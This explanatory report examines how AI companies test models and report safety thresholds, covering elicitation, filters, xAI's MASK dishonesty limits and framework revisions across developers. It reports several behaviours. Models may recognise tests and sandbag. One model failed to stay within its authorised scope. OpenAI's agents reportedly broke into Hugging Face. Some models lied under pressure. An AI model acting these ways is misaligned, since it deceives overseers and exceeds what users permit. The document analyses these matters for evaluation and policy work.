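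*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or miss some of what a model can do. It also says testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a model without safety training or the chance to train it for dangerous tasks. If a developer relies on these advantages in its safety argument, it also has to stop attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

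Elicitation also includes the tools a model is given. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of biologists and other experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools and "not necessarily" to the model's ability. The same model might have scored higher with better software. But Anthropic also found weaknesses in the model itself, such as poor judgement about which ideas were new, and Mowshowitz agrees with its decision that the model had not reached CB-2.

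Outsiders rarely learn enough to judge the testers' effort. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers underestimate their models through weak elicitation and publish too little to show by how much. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers could keep their best methods private and instead show that their scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, does at least as well as a published baseline. The post also accepts weak elicitation for models far from the danger threshold, provided the developer tests thoroughly by the time a model crosses it.

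Better elicitation can't fix a test that measures the wrong ability. The research group Epoch AI writes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests arguably miss the physical difficulties of making a biological weapon. It found no strong evidence in the tests that models could enable amateurs to make one, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its third tier of safeguards.

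### Safeguards on or off

Developers often surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a model answers 3% of forbidden prompts and a filter stops 80% of those answers, users receive a forbidden answer to 0.6% of the prompts. If the limit is 1%, the product passes but the model alone fails. The product's score is more useful to an ordinary customer, but the model's own score matters more if someone might get around the filter. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* similarly distinguishes questions about the model from questions about what people can do with it, including whether an attacker can break through its protections.

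Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, the only difference is that Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The two products could therefore score differently on a test run with safeguards on, but would score the same on a test of the model alone.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they relaxed the security filters. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that several OpenAI models would give detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Both companies cautioned that the tests did not accurately reflect their commercial products. Such tests can also be dangerous to run. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

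The product's standing instructions can change a result even without a filter. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports how often two models acknowledged other points of view in political conversations. When testers reached the models directly through the programming interface (API), Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41.4% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 45.7%. On claude.ai, where the instructions tell Claude to treat different views even-handedly, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 60.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 52.9%. If Anthropic required 50%, Sonnet 5.5 would pass on the website and fail through the API.

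Anthropic therefore asks developers to document how they configured each test, so that others can reproduce it. According to Ryan, the company's three priorities are defining what to measure before testing, checking model graders against human judgement, and reporting statistical uncertainty. A developer could do all of this and publish it beside a pass without revealing any dangerous prompts.

### Models that recognise a test

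A well-documented test can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models are better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

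Developers now warn readers that models may recognise tests. OpenAI mentions signs of this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's recent cards describe efforts to make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real internal transcripts. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to Anthropic, a model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can.

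It is hard to say how much test recognition has improved published results. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* notes that the model's awareness of its situation could explain much of its better safety record, but concludes from other evidence that it probably wasn't the main reason. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* cites test recognition as one reason to think that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes beyond the evidence, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

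When models can recognise a test, evidence that they lack a dangerous ability weakens more than evidence that they have one. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that a test can confirm an ability but can't prove its absence. This problem gets worse if a model can deliberately underperform. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 have a dangerous ability. If they all try, the test gives a high score to 90 of those 100, and to 5 of the others by mistake. If the able models hold back half the time, only 45 of them score high. Most high scorers still have the ability (45 of 50, compared with 90 of 95), but the number of low scorers that have it rises from 10 of 105 to 55 of 150.

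| Conclusion | Wrong if every model tries | Wrong if able models hold back half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, so the model lacks the ability | 10 of 105 (10%) | 55 of 150 (37%) |
| High score, so the model has the ability | 5 of 95 (5%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The number of dangerous models the test wrongly clears rises from 10 to 55, while the number of harmless models it wrongly flags stays at 5.

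The difference is smaller for tests of conduct, because a model may misbehave in a test it doesn't take seriously. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models.

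## Who sets the thresholds and how they change

The company usually sets the threshold for a pass, and it can later change the threshold or the test. Two passes from the same company may therefore mean different things.

### Ways to choose a limit

A developer can set a threshold by working backwards from the harm it will tolerate. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day contain a request for forbidden content, and the developer will accept two forbidden answers a day. The threshold is then a failure rate of 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. If use grows tenfold, the threshold has to fall to 0.02% to keep the harm the same. A developer that leaves it at 0.2% is accepting 20 forbidden answers a day, but can still report that its model "satisfied required launch thresholds".

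For severe risks, developers do start from harm, but they stop before reaching a number of this kind. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrated on events that would kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Both companies say how bad an event would have to be, but not how likely they would let it become, so nobody can derive a maximum test score from either description.

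It is easier to require that a new model be no worse than the last one. xAI used this standard when it released Grok 4.20 in April 2026, writing that with safeguards the model did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models". Any comparison with the previous model allows safety to decline slowly over successive models.

A developer can also compare its model with competitors' models. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a public set of hacking exercises, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". Its argument is that an attacker could do as much with another company's model. This is fair if the other model is just as easy to misuse, but a competitor may have stronger safeguards or may offer its best model only to customers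 it has checked. The method also raises xAI's limit whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, without anyone at xAI deciding that the extra risk is acceptable.

Human experts offer a more stable reference point. xAI's *RMF Draft* (February 2025) listed a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and gave a placeholder limit of "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI left the real figure for a later version, but the version it published in August had no limit for this test. Grok 4 scored 55% on the test with safeguards removed. xAI may have meant the draft limit to apply with safeguards in place, so the score and the limit aren't necessarily comparable. If it meant the limit to apply to the model alone, it would have had to hold back Grok 4 or abandon the limit.

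A developer can choose a limit that it knows its models can meet. This is sensible for a first attempt, since a limit that no model can meet will probably be ignored, but passing such a limit is better evidence of what the technology can do than of whether it is safe.

Developers disclose different parts of this process. Google and Meta explain how they get from a harm to a description of a dangerous ability, but they don't publish a numerical threshold for it. OpenAI has explained at least one numerical threshold, for biology, which it set at the score of a strong human expert. Google says only that expert teams developed its content safety limits. xAI published two numerical limits in August 2025 but didn't explain how it chose them.

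### xAI's limit on dishonesty

One of xAI's two limits applied to MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The tester gives the model a reason to lie and records its answer, then asks in a neutral setting what it believes. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. xAI required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" to release a model.

xAI also published the scores, so readers can compare them with the limit themselves. The figures for Grok 4.1 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

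| Model | Dishonesty rate | Distance from the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7 points below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 21.9 points above |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 3 points below |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 13 points above |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 1 point below |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 4 points below |
| Grok 4.20, on a modified test | 27% | 23 points below |

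The second row shows a clear breach. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. In it, xAI acknowledged that the model was more dishonest than Grok 4 but didn't mention the limit. It wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI had stated its limit without an exception for programming models, though this reasoning could justify a separate limit for them. It also noted in the card that people could use the model for ordinary chat.

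Grok 4 Fast met the limit when it reasoned before answering and exceeded it when it didn't, and xAI offered customers both modes. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a short instruction to be truthful reduced the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. The second figure is still above the limit, and xAI didn't include the instruction in the version it deployed. It recommended that developers add it where truthfulness is especially important. If xAI had published only a verdict, it could have written that Grok 4 Fast met the limit, based on the reasoning mode alone.

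Grok 4.1 narrowly passed in both modes. MASK has 1,000 questions, so a score of 49% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the true rate could well have been above 50%. The score was also six points higher than Grok 4's, which had been seven points below the limit. A reader told only that both models were "below the threshold" would not have known that honesty was getting worse.

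The published number also lets readers ask whether the limit is strict enough. *The MASK Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that models lied 20% to 60% of the time under pressure. A limit of 50% is near the top of that range, so many of those models could have passed without improving. xAI also named the test, which made it possible for critics to dispute that choice. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", although xAI put the limit in its chapter on loss of control. If the objection is right, meeting even a 5% limit would be little evidence of whether people could lose control of a Grok model.

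xAI's other limit shows what happens when a company publishes the limit without the score. xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, using a set of questions it had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast give refusal rates for harmful requests in general, but no separate score for this set. For Grok 4.20, xAI reported that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge. A filter that stops 96% of them would meet the limit and one that stops 94% would not, and a company might describe either as stopping almost all.

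### How the number disappeared

xAI kept both limits in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a version from 30 December that it wrote to comply with a new Californian law. It did change the harms it concentrated on. The earlier standard of more than a hundred deaths became the law's standard, which includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither number. xAI now releases a model if it judges the risks "acceptable", after reviewing "risk tiers" and adding "appropriate safety margins". The framework doesn't say what the tiers are or how wide the margins should be. xAI bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. A breach like that of Grok Code Fast 1 would be much harder to spot under these rules,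 because a reader would have to show that xAI's judgement was wrong, not just that 71.9 is more than 50.

The test changed too. The company, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, included a measure called MASK-Rectified in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that the grader no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. On this measure, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.90% of the time.

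The correction is reasonable, because a model that plays a villain at a user's request isn't trying to deceive anyone. But it means the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on an earlier modification of the test, and readers can't tell how much of the fall to below 2% comes from more honest models and how much from more lenient grading. SpaceXAI could have separated the two effects by grading one model's answers both ways.

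The example also shows why a developer has to reconsider its limit when it changes the test. The dishonesty rate almost tripled between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but both would have passed easily under the old limit of 50%, which is 26 times the newer model's rate. That limit was already lenient on the original test and would have been useless on the corrected one. xAI had good reason to replace it, but the new standard doesn't include a number.

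### Google's four frameworks

Google has never published numerical limits of this kind for its alert thresholds, so its revisions are harder to follow. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026.

In the February 2025 version, Google removed autonomy from its list of risks, saying that a new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposely undermines human control, mostly covered it. The new version also let Google adjust an alert threshold if models were improving so fast that the safety buffer was no longer adequate. As written, this is a reason to make the threshold stricter, but Google DeepMind keeps the values secret, so outsiders wouldn't notice an adjustment in either direction.

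In the same version, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" what other organisations did, arguing that some safeguards do little good unless every developer of similarly capable models applies them. This makes some sense for security, because if five companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its model from theft, a thief can rob one of the other four. But a reader who sees "we follow our framework" has to know what Google's competitors are doing to understand what Google has promised.

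The most important change to the meaning of a pass came from rewording a capability level. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the level for help with cyberattacks if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by "an order of magnitude or more", compared with the AI tools of 2024. By November, when Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro, a model reached the first cyber level if it gave enough help "for additional expected harm at severe scale".

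Suppose an attack costs $1 million with the tools of 2024, and a new model reduces the cost to $300,000. Under the old wording, the model is below the level, because the cost would have to fall to $100,000. Under the new wording, whether the model reaches the level depends on how many more attacks there would be at the lower price and how much damage they would do. Google could reasonably decide either way. The new definition is closer to what people care about, but harder for an outsider to apply.

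Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest treatment. The September version of the framework also added a level for harmful manipulation. In its safety case reviews, Google has to show in detail that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. It extended these reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, so a model that only Google's staff use can now require a review if it has reached an advanced level for AI research.

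In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks earlier. A model can now reach a tracked level without reaching a critical one. Google reported "not reached" for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, before the tracked levels existed, so that result doesn't show whether the model would have reached any of them.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, keeping only two levels, High and Critical, and dropping persuasion as a category. A year earlier, it had rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because of persuasion. Under the new version, an equally persuasive model would receive no rating for persuasion.

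OpenAI also said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which could lower the standard an OpenAI model has to meet. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly before making it, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The announcement matters most to readers because OpenAI can't use the clause in secret without breaking that promise.

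Anthropic changed what happens when a model fails. It had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

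The new policy relies on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work. In a Risk Report, Anthropic makes a case about the remaining risks and lists weaknesses in its own evidence. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. Readers may well learn more from a Risk Report than from a list of passes. But under the old policy, they could infer from Anthropic's continued work that the company considered its safeguards adequate. They can no longer infer this, since the company might now be continuing because a competitor is close behind.

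Meta published the second version of its framework in April 2026. Two company officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign each model one of three ratings: critical, high, or moderate and lower. Either officer can approve the release. Meta doesn't apply a fixed set of tests to every model, because it regards the evaluation of AI as "a nascent science" and expects suitable tests to change. Two models with the same rating may therefore have taken different tests. But Meta promises to publish the evaluations behind each rating, with results for comparable models and human experts where relevant, so readers should be able to see when the tests differ.

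### Should companies set their own limits?

Newman, Raman and colleagues argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough, because the risks fall on everyone. They wrote in June 2025, when Google had just reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They believed that models were getting close to the companies' limits and that somebody had to be able to refuse a release.

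Newman and colleagues note that companies' frameworks differ in scope, use different categories, and often leave their methods unclear. No outsider can hold a company to its framework. Makers of food and medicines, by contrast, don't have the final word on whether their own products are safe. Newman and colleagues also cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing large-scale harm, though some thought this might depend on a legitimate third party setting the thresholds.

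Newman and colleagues want governments, universities, standards bodies and civil society groups to help choose the thresholds as well as check whether models stay below them. They also want government AI safety institutes to monitor how close models are to the thresholds and give warning as they approach. They don't count industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the associations' money. In a separate white paper, they recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and economic disruption, with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty.

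The companies' best reply is that the early limits rested on poor science. Google called its February 2025 framework "exploratory and based on early research" and expected it to change substantially. The history of MASK supports this reply. If a regulator had written xAI's 50% limit into law in August 2025, the law would have required companies to meet a lenient limit on a test that counted role-play as lying. Medicines regulators can rely on well-established methods for clinical trials, whereas tests of AI models can become too easy within months.

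Improving science is a strong reason to revise thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let companies revise them alone. A public body would also have to change its thresholds as the science improved, but it could be required to publish the old threshold, the new one and its reasons, and to hear objections before the change took effect.

The timing of a revision also matters. A company that moves a limit just before a model would have exceeded it deserves more suspicion than one that moves it when no model's result depends on it. By this test, xAI's removal of the dishonesty limit in June 2026 looks fairly innocent, because its previous flagship had passed by 23 points and xAI had no obvious need for a weaker rule. The worse episode was in August 2025, when xAI released a model that exceeded the limit while it was in force.

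Google's new definition of the cyber level is harder to judge. In the spring of 2025, Google wrote that a model might reach the level within a few months. It then changed the definition, and in November it found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the level. The timing doesn't show that Google changed the wording to get this result, and the new definition isn't obviously easier to satisfy. Google could remove the doubt by saying whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the level under the old definition. Any developer that changes a threshold could do the same.

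### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that not every company sets its limits where its next model will pass, since such limits would never stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

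A model exceeds its authorised scope when it does something the user or operator hasn't permitted. For example, an agent asked to repair one program might change another program's settings. This is a failure of conduct, not a dangerous ability in itself, though it becomes more serious as models become more capable.

The decision is more convincing than a statement that a model has passed, because OpenAI gave up a product launch. It shows that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that a fixed limit did so. "Reliably" implies some standard, but the description gives neither a failure rate nor a limit. OpenAI might have set a maximum before the tests, or its leaders might have decided afterwards that the results were too worrying. In the second case, the same results might not stop a release next year, when the leaders or the competition may be different.

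Publishing a limit doesn't force a company to obey it, but it lets outsiders notice when the company doesn't. xAI published its limit on dishonesty and released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded it. OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra over a standard whose value readers don't know.

Readers are also likely to hear about passes far more often than failures, even if thresholds work well. If a developer tests ten models, holds back four that fail and releases the other six, it publishes six system cards that all report passes. The public won't learn of the four failures unless the company announces them or somebody tells a journalist. Readers would therefore see only passes from a developer with strict thresholds, and also from one whose thresholds never block a release. To tell the two apart, they would need to know how many candidates failed and what the developer did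 about them.

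## Reasons for withholding the numbers, and the replies

A company that reports only a pass withholds at least the prompts, the number of prompts, the failure rate, the limit, and the margin between the rate and the limit. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, but a reason that justifies withholding the prompts may not justify withholding the failure rate. The table shows how much secrecy each of the usual reasons justifies.

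| Reason | Prompts | Failure rate | Number of prompts | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | Yes | In a few cases | No | In a few cases | In a few cases |
| Training on the test | Yes | No | No | Hardly | No |
| False rankings | No | Weakly | No | No | Weakly |
| Child-safety law | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trade secrets | Yes | Before release | No | No | Before release |
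| Punishment for candour | No | In the company's interest | No | In the company's interest | In the company's interest |

Anyone who knows two of the rate, the limit and the margin can work out the third. A company with a good reason to keep its limit secret can therefore publish the rate or the margin, but not both.

### Help for attackers

A developer tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon by asking it the questions a weapon-maker would need answered, so a good answer key is close to a set of instructions. In a test of safeguards, a prompt that gets a forbidden answer is a working attack until the developer fixes the weakness. A company that published either would help the people it was trying to stop.

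An overall rate doesn't reveal the individual test requests. Nobody can reconstruct a forbidden request from Anthropic's figure of 98.76% harmless responses for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI published Astra's scores on seven biology tests next to its indicative thresholds, even though some of those tests use data that OpenAI keeps private.

Publishing some rates would help attackers. Suppose a developer tries 20 methods of attack with 100 prompts each, and the model fails on 12 of the 2,000 prompts, or 0.6%. If 9 of the failures come from one method, that method works 9% of the time. An attacker who knows this needs about 11 attempts on average to succeed, while one who picks methods at random needs about 167. The developer therefore has good reason to withhold the rate for each method until it has fixed the weakness. It has much less reason to withhold rates by subject, which would show parents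 that a model does badly on self-harm without showing anyone how to get past its safeguards.

Publishing a score can also be dangerous if the test is very narrow. If a model scores high on a test of whether it can defeat one particular security check, attackers learn what to use it for. Publishing a threshold can reveal just as much if it lists the steps a model must get right, because attackers then learn which steps the experts consider hardest.

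Criminals might also use capability scores to choose a model. This matters little for Astra's cyber scores, since OpenAI has already announced that the model is Critical. It matters more for a model just below a threshold, whose developer has reported only "not reached". That developer could reasonably give the score to a government institute in confidence instead of publishing it.

### Training on the test

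Once a developer publishes its prompts, they can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then do well on the test without being any safer. A company can also train for a test deliberately. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment tests.

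If a developer publishes a test's prompts, other companies can train on them. This is a good reason to keep most prompts secret while the test is in use. The developer can still publish a few examples and release the rest when it retires the test. But secrecy doesn't prevent the developer itself from training on the test.

Withholding the rate doesn't remove the temptation to improve the figure instead of safety. One argument for withholding it is that competing on a published figure would create this temptation, but a company that can't launch a model until it passes already has it.

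A more unusual risk of publishing the limit is that a model could learn it from training data and deliberately score just below it in a test of dangerous abilities. But a model trying to look harmless could score far below the limit without knowing where it was.

### False rankings

Publishing failure counts can make a company look worse for testing thoroughly. Suppose company A writes 1,000 prompts that try hard to break its model, which fails on 30. Company B writes 1,000 easy prompts, and its model fails on 5. A newspaper reports that B's model is six times as safe, although B's model would have failed on 60 of A's prompts.

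The risk is real because companies' tests have little in common. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to fit the most useful evidence about each model onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. They collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. Companies often tested different things, and even when they used the same benchmark, they might use different versions, tools or settings. Two companies could therefore both publish long tables of results and give readers few direct comparisons. Companies often write their own tests because existing ones no longer capture the risks they care about, so Campsie and colleagues don't blame them for doing it.

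But readers can draw false comparisons from passes too. If A and B both report that they "satisfied required launch thresholds", readers will probably assume, wrongly, that their models are equally safe. The companies could help readers avoid both mistakes by publishing more, such as who wrote the prompts and how hard the prompts were.

A rate from a private test is useful even when it isn't used to rank companies. A company's customers could compare its new model with its last one on the same prompts, as Google invites readers to do when it publishes changes. Leaving out the rates doesn't prevent misreadings either, as the confusion over Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4.1% showed.

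### Child-safety material

In the United States, Britain and many other countries, possessing or distributing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, so a company can't publish such images as test data. The law may also restrict what the company can test, because any forbidden content a tester gets an image model to produce may itself be illegal.

A statement that a model failed on 3 of 5,000 prompts contains none of this material. The law can explain why Google doesn't publish its child-safety prompts, but not why it doesn't publish the number of prompts, the number of failures or the limit. If the law keeps a developer from running some tests, the developer has more reason to say which tests it ran, because a pass then covers less than readers would expect.

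If the numbers were published, some offenders might look for the model with the highest failure rate, but parents and schools would use the same figure to avoid that model, and its developer would be under more pressure to improve it.

### Trade secrets

Experts take a long time to develop good prompts and reliable graders, and a competitor could copy them without that effort. Elicitation methods may be even more valuable, because a technique that gets the most out of a model in a test could also improve a product. The Seoul commitments include an exception for sensitive commercial information.

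A failure rate is much less useful to a competitor. Companies advertise their models by publishing coding and mathematics scores, from which competitors can learn at least as much. A capability score might reveal a company's progress on an unreleased model, but competitors can use the model themselves once it is available to customers. The limit shows how much risk a company accepts, but knowing that it is 1% wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

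### Punishment for candour

A company that publishes a failure rate of 0.6% may see it in a headline, while a competitor that reports only a pass gives journalists no figure to quote. Customers may move to the competitor even if its model is worse. In a lawsuit, a lawyer could cite the rate as evidence that the company knew its model would sometimes do harm. Publishing the limit could be even more damaging, because a company with a limit of 0.1% for child safety would be announcing that it tolerates one forbidden answer in every thousand test prompts.

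Unlike the others, this reason applies directly to the rate and the limit, and it fits some of what has happened. xAI drew criticism for its published limit on dishonesty. Google can't draw the same criticism for its alert thresholds, because they are secret. OpenAI published much more about Astra than it had to, and Mowshowitz wrote that the system card was "screaming that things are horribly wrong".

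Secrecy can hurt companies too. OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of safety results, after critics claimed it wasn't taking safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The page covers how often models produce harmful content and how easily people can get around their safeguards. Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, calls the recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on misaligned models "good things". Keeping a rate secret may not help much in court, because a judge can order a company to hand over its internal results. A jury might then think worse of a company that knew the rate and didn't tell its customers.

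The public also has a reason to let companies withhold the numbers. If publishing failures hurts a company, it may look less hard for them, by writing easier prompts or stopping a test early. That would be worse than secrecy, since even the company wouldn't know how often its model failed. One answer is to have every company publish the same figures, so that none suffers for being the only one to do so, though voluntary disclosure can't guarantee that they all will.

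### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies with good results will publish them without being told to, and that customers will assume the worst about companies that don't.

Suppose five companies have models with failure rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5%. Customers know these five rates but not which company has which. If no company publishes its rate, customers assume that each model has the average rate, 0.3%. The two best companies then publish, because their rates are lower. Customers now assume an average of 0.4% for the three silent companies, so the company with 0.3% publishes, and then the one with 0.4% does too. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 0.5%.

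The argument assumes that publishing does a company almost no harm. Suppose instead that the bad publicity from any published figure hurts a company as much as an extra 0.18 points on its failure rate. The best company still publishes, because it gains 0.2 points. Customers then assume an average of 0.35% for the other four. The company with 0.2% would gain only 0.15 points by publishing, so it stays silent, and so do the three with higher rates. Customers can now infer very little from silence, because a silent company's rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.5%.

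Customers must also be able to trust the figures. If the worst company can get a rate of 0.1% by writing easier prompts, the best company gains nothing by publishing its own 0.1%. Mowshowitz is fairly optimistic about this problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he compares alignment tests with bond ratings. If an agency rates a bond too highly, the bond will probably pay out anyway, and nobody will learn of the mistake. But if a company claims that its model is honest and the model keeps lying, users will complain online within 48 hours.

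He is probably right about common failures. But few users would notice if a model answered 0.5% of dangerous requests instead of 0.1%, and the people who make such requests are unlikely to report the answers they get. For rare failures, readers therefore have to rely on the system card, much as investors rely on a bond rating.

When a company publishes no figure, readers also may not be able to tell whether it has one. OpenAI released its o3-pro model without a system card. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a reaction quoted in a forum comment by Parv Mahajan that if the company had skipped a full assessment, for example because the results would have been too similar to earlier ones, "they should just say that". OpenAI later did so for a version of GPT-5 that used more computation, explaining in the system card that it hadn't repeated the safety tests because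 it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies".

Google's silence about its failure rates is easier to interpret in this respect, since it needs those rates to calculate the changes it publishes.

Finally, customers have to notice that a figure is missing. A pass makes this harder because it sounds like a result. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, and few customers will read that far to look for a missing number. A missing failure rate is therefore only weak evidence of a bad one. The evidence is stronger when a company published the same figure for earlier models and then stopped, since it evidently has the test and was once willing to accept the drawbacks of publishing the result.

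### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra is concerned with loss-of-control risk, the danger that people will become unable to stop or correct AI systems. After the incidents of summer 2026, there was much discussion of having outside evaluators verify companies' safety claims. Cotra considers this valuable but premature, because the claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and no company has made public claims covering all the important questions.

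She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much as possible of the basis for their conclusions. She calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

A threshold statement shows why verification isn't enough. An auditor who confirmed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had met its child-safety thresholds would show only that Google had reported the comparison correctly. If Google published a description of the tests, the counts and the limits, a child-protection specialist could disagree with the company's judgement.

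Cotra expects evidence transparency to have three benefits. The first is that companies could learn from one another's safety work. Sharing details privately is socially and legally hard, so they read each other's papers and system cards, which usually aren't detailed enough to copy a method from.

The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies could help set standards. They now know far too little about what the companies do to do so. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they have much less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, so Cotra expects them to weigh safety against speed differently.

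Third, the public could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, readers can't tell whether it investigated properly. Requiring evaluators to explain their evidence and methods would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one without readers noticing.

Cotra concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and must remove companies' intellectual property. Her example is METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Companies could likewise keep the prompts for their own tests private and publish the results.

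Her principle fits loss of control better than biological weapons, where some of the evidence is itself dangerous. It also leaves readers with a lot of work. Campsie and colleagues point out that people already rely on Mowshowitz's analyses of system cards, some of them as long as a book. But even a few expert readers can make a difference. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, disputes several of OpenAI's claims about what Astra can't do. Those claims could be examined because OpenAI had published its evidence.

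### David Robinson and OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and of the safety reports the company published with each major launch. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the technical teams' work to the interested public. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

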